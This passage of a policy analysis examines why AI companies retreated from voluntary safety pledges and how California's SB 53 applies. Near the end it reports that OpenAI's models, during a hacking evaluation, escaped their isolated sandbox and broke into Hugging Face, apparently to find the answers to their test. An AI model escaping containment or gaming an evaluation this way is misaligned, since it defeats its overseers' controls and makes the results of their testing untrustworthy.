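Hermle and Leicht's reasoning didn't rely on anyone's compliance record, yet it fits all four retreats from pausing. But their prediction is too broad to show which company will retreat first, and Anthropic kept its limits on military use even when they were very inconvenient.

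Competition also doesn't easily explain the timing, because the companies were already racing one another when they made these pledges in 2023 and 2024. The explanation works only if the stakes have grown since then, as Gallagher argues. That is plausible, since a pause that would have lost a company a few customers when it was small might now cost it billions of dollars in revenue.

The events of 12 September 2026 support the idea that these companies find restraint easier when their rivals accept it too. The leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk, whose company had the weakest record, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after Amodei published his essay.

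Endorsing a slowdown is easy, though. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. When Anthropic announced its delay of at least six weeks in November, it showed that a leading company can slow down alone for a short time, even though competition makes pausing difficult.

### Was the pause promise badly designed?

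Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, puts more weight on the design of the old one. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, he writes that the revision was primarily about learning from the old policy's flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already known by then.

One flaw was that the policy gave Anthropic's staff a reason not to find their own models dangerous. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which would be a major setback. Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Any pledge like this creates the same incentive, which gets stronger as models become more capable.

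Anthropic also couldn't meet the higher requirements. People generally understood them to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would reach the level that triggered these requirements within two years. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND calls the relevant security standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to comply on that schedule except to pause, potentially for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

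The thresholds were also hard to measure. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons by giving many busy teams a shared public goal. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. This fits the prediction that a company will keep the parts of a pledge that worked.

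His explanation depends on competition more than he suggests. A requirement that takes years to meet is mainly a problem because rivals won't wait. Uncertain test results could equally justify a stricter rule, under which a company waits until it can show that the risk is low. Anthropic's old policy tended toward this stricter approach, and the company followed it when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 without proof that they were necessary.

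Critics also dispute Karnofsky's claim that people misread the policy as binding. One person who replied to *responsible scaling policy v3* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the policy as an explicit commitment in almost every conversation about it and had told him to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments, so he may not have known what its employees were telling people.

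GovAI's analysts think honesty about a company's constraints is better than a commitment it won't keep, but they worry that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse. Karnofsky answers that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy, so admitting this loses little. He may be right about companies that never meant their promises, but if a company did mean them, its staff and customers could cite the promises when they wanted it to stop.

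### Pledges that nobody enforces

OpenAI's computing pledge best supports this explanation. Outsiders couldn't see how the company divided its computing power, and no regulator could fine it for giving the team less than it had promised. Short and Toffel's study also supports the explanation, since it found that factories followed through more often when regulators watched them closely.

But xAI broke a numerical limit that it had published itself, and anyone could compare the test score with that limit. Letting outsiders see a breach evidently isn't enough to prevent one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside evaluators can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour unless someone also requires it to fix them.

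Outside checks also depend on employees who are willing to share information. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly giving confidential information to independent evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Duball summarizes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One of them had been OpenAI's contact for two outside groups reviewing a security incident. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Even if they had, the dismissals may make other staff more cautious about helping evaluators.

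The lack of enforcement explains how companies could abandon pledges with few consequences, but not why they wanted to, which competition helps explain.

### Did California's law replace the pledges?

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If companies dropped voluntary pledges because the law had made them redundant, the public would have lost little.

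That explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's promise to pause. CSIS found that modest state bills resembling existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. SB 53 therefore gave legal force to practices that many companies had already accepted, and it contains no duty to pause that could replace the promise. The timing doesn't fit either, because Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed SB 53.

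The law may still have encouraged Anthropic to write a weaker document for regulators. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework and designated it, instead of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the document that satisfies the law. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the new document significantly thinner. It sorts risks into tiers, but she argues that it doesn't bind the company to any particular safeguard at each tier. Anthropic's detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, and the state can't fine the company for breaking them.

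Anthropic describes the same arrangement more favourably, saying that its voluntary policy sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law, while its compliance framework explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said the law prevents companies from later "quietly" abandoning their transparency practices.

Both descriptions can be accurate. A company has a good reason to keep an experimental policy separate from a legal document, since lawyers would otherwise resist every ambitious goal. But the law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, as Gallagher worries. Suppose a company writes in its compliance framework that it will test every model for 30 days before release. If it stops after 29 days, it has broken the law. If it had instead promised to test models "for an appropriate period", a violation would be hard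 to prove.

The fine is too small to give these companies much reason to write less, but a public lawsuit by the attorney general could hurt them much more.

SB 53 also added protections that the pledges lacked. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report problems internally, and the law bans retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) adds that developers must remind relevant staff of these rights every year.

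On this evidence, the law probably helped most with companies that had promised little, because they now have to publish a compliance framework and follow it. It did less for the strictest pledges. Anthropic is only one case, though. A fair test would compare every developer's framework with its earlier voluntary promises.

California could still demand more detail in frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the level of detail among the choices the state faces in carrying out the law. The policy analyst Dean Ball says leaving the details to companies is arguably a strength while the technology changes so fast. Gallagher partly agrees, but answers that no one lets a public company write the accounting rules its auditors apply. She points to a proposal in which the government sets the desired results and licensed private bodies work out the technical methods. That would keep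 legislators out of the details without letting developers choose their own standard.

### Enforcement so far

The first major test of SB 53, California's AI law, came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters and confined them to an isolated environment. The models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to their test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report this. The reporting rule covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

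Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials agreed the incident fell below the threshold. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Despite its mixed record on its own pledges, the company was asking for a binding rule, but only after a public failure had already made new rules more likely.

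Bonta's office then investigated and subpoenaed OpenAI, and sued it in November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. In the same month, four campaign groups sued all five companies under the state's Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

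No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The deception claim matters most for safety pledges, because a company can mislead the public in any document, including one that SB 53 doesn't cover. If courts accept such claims, breaking a voluntary pledge could become expensive. Companies would then have a stronger reason both to keep their specific promises and to stop making them.
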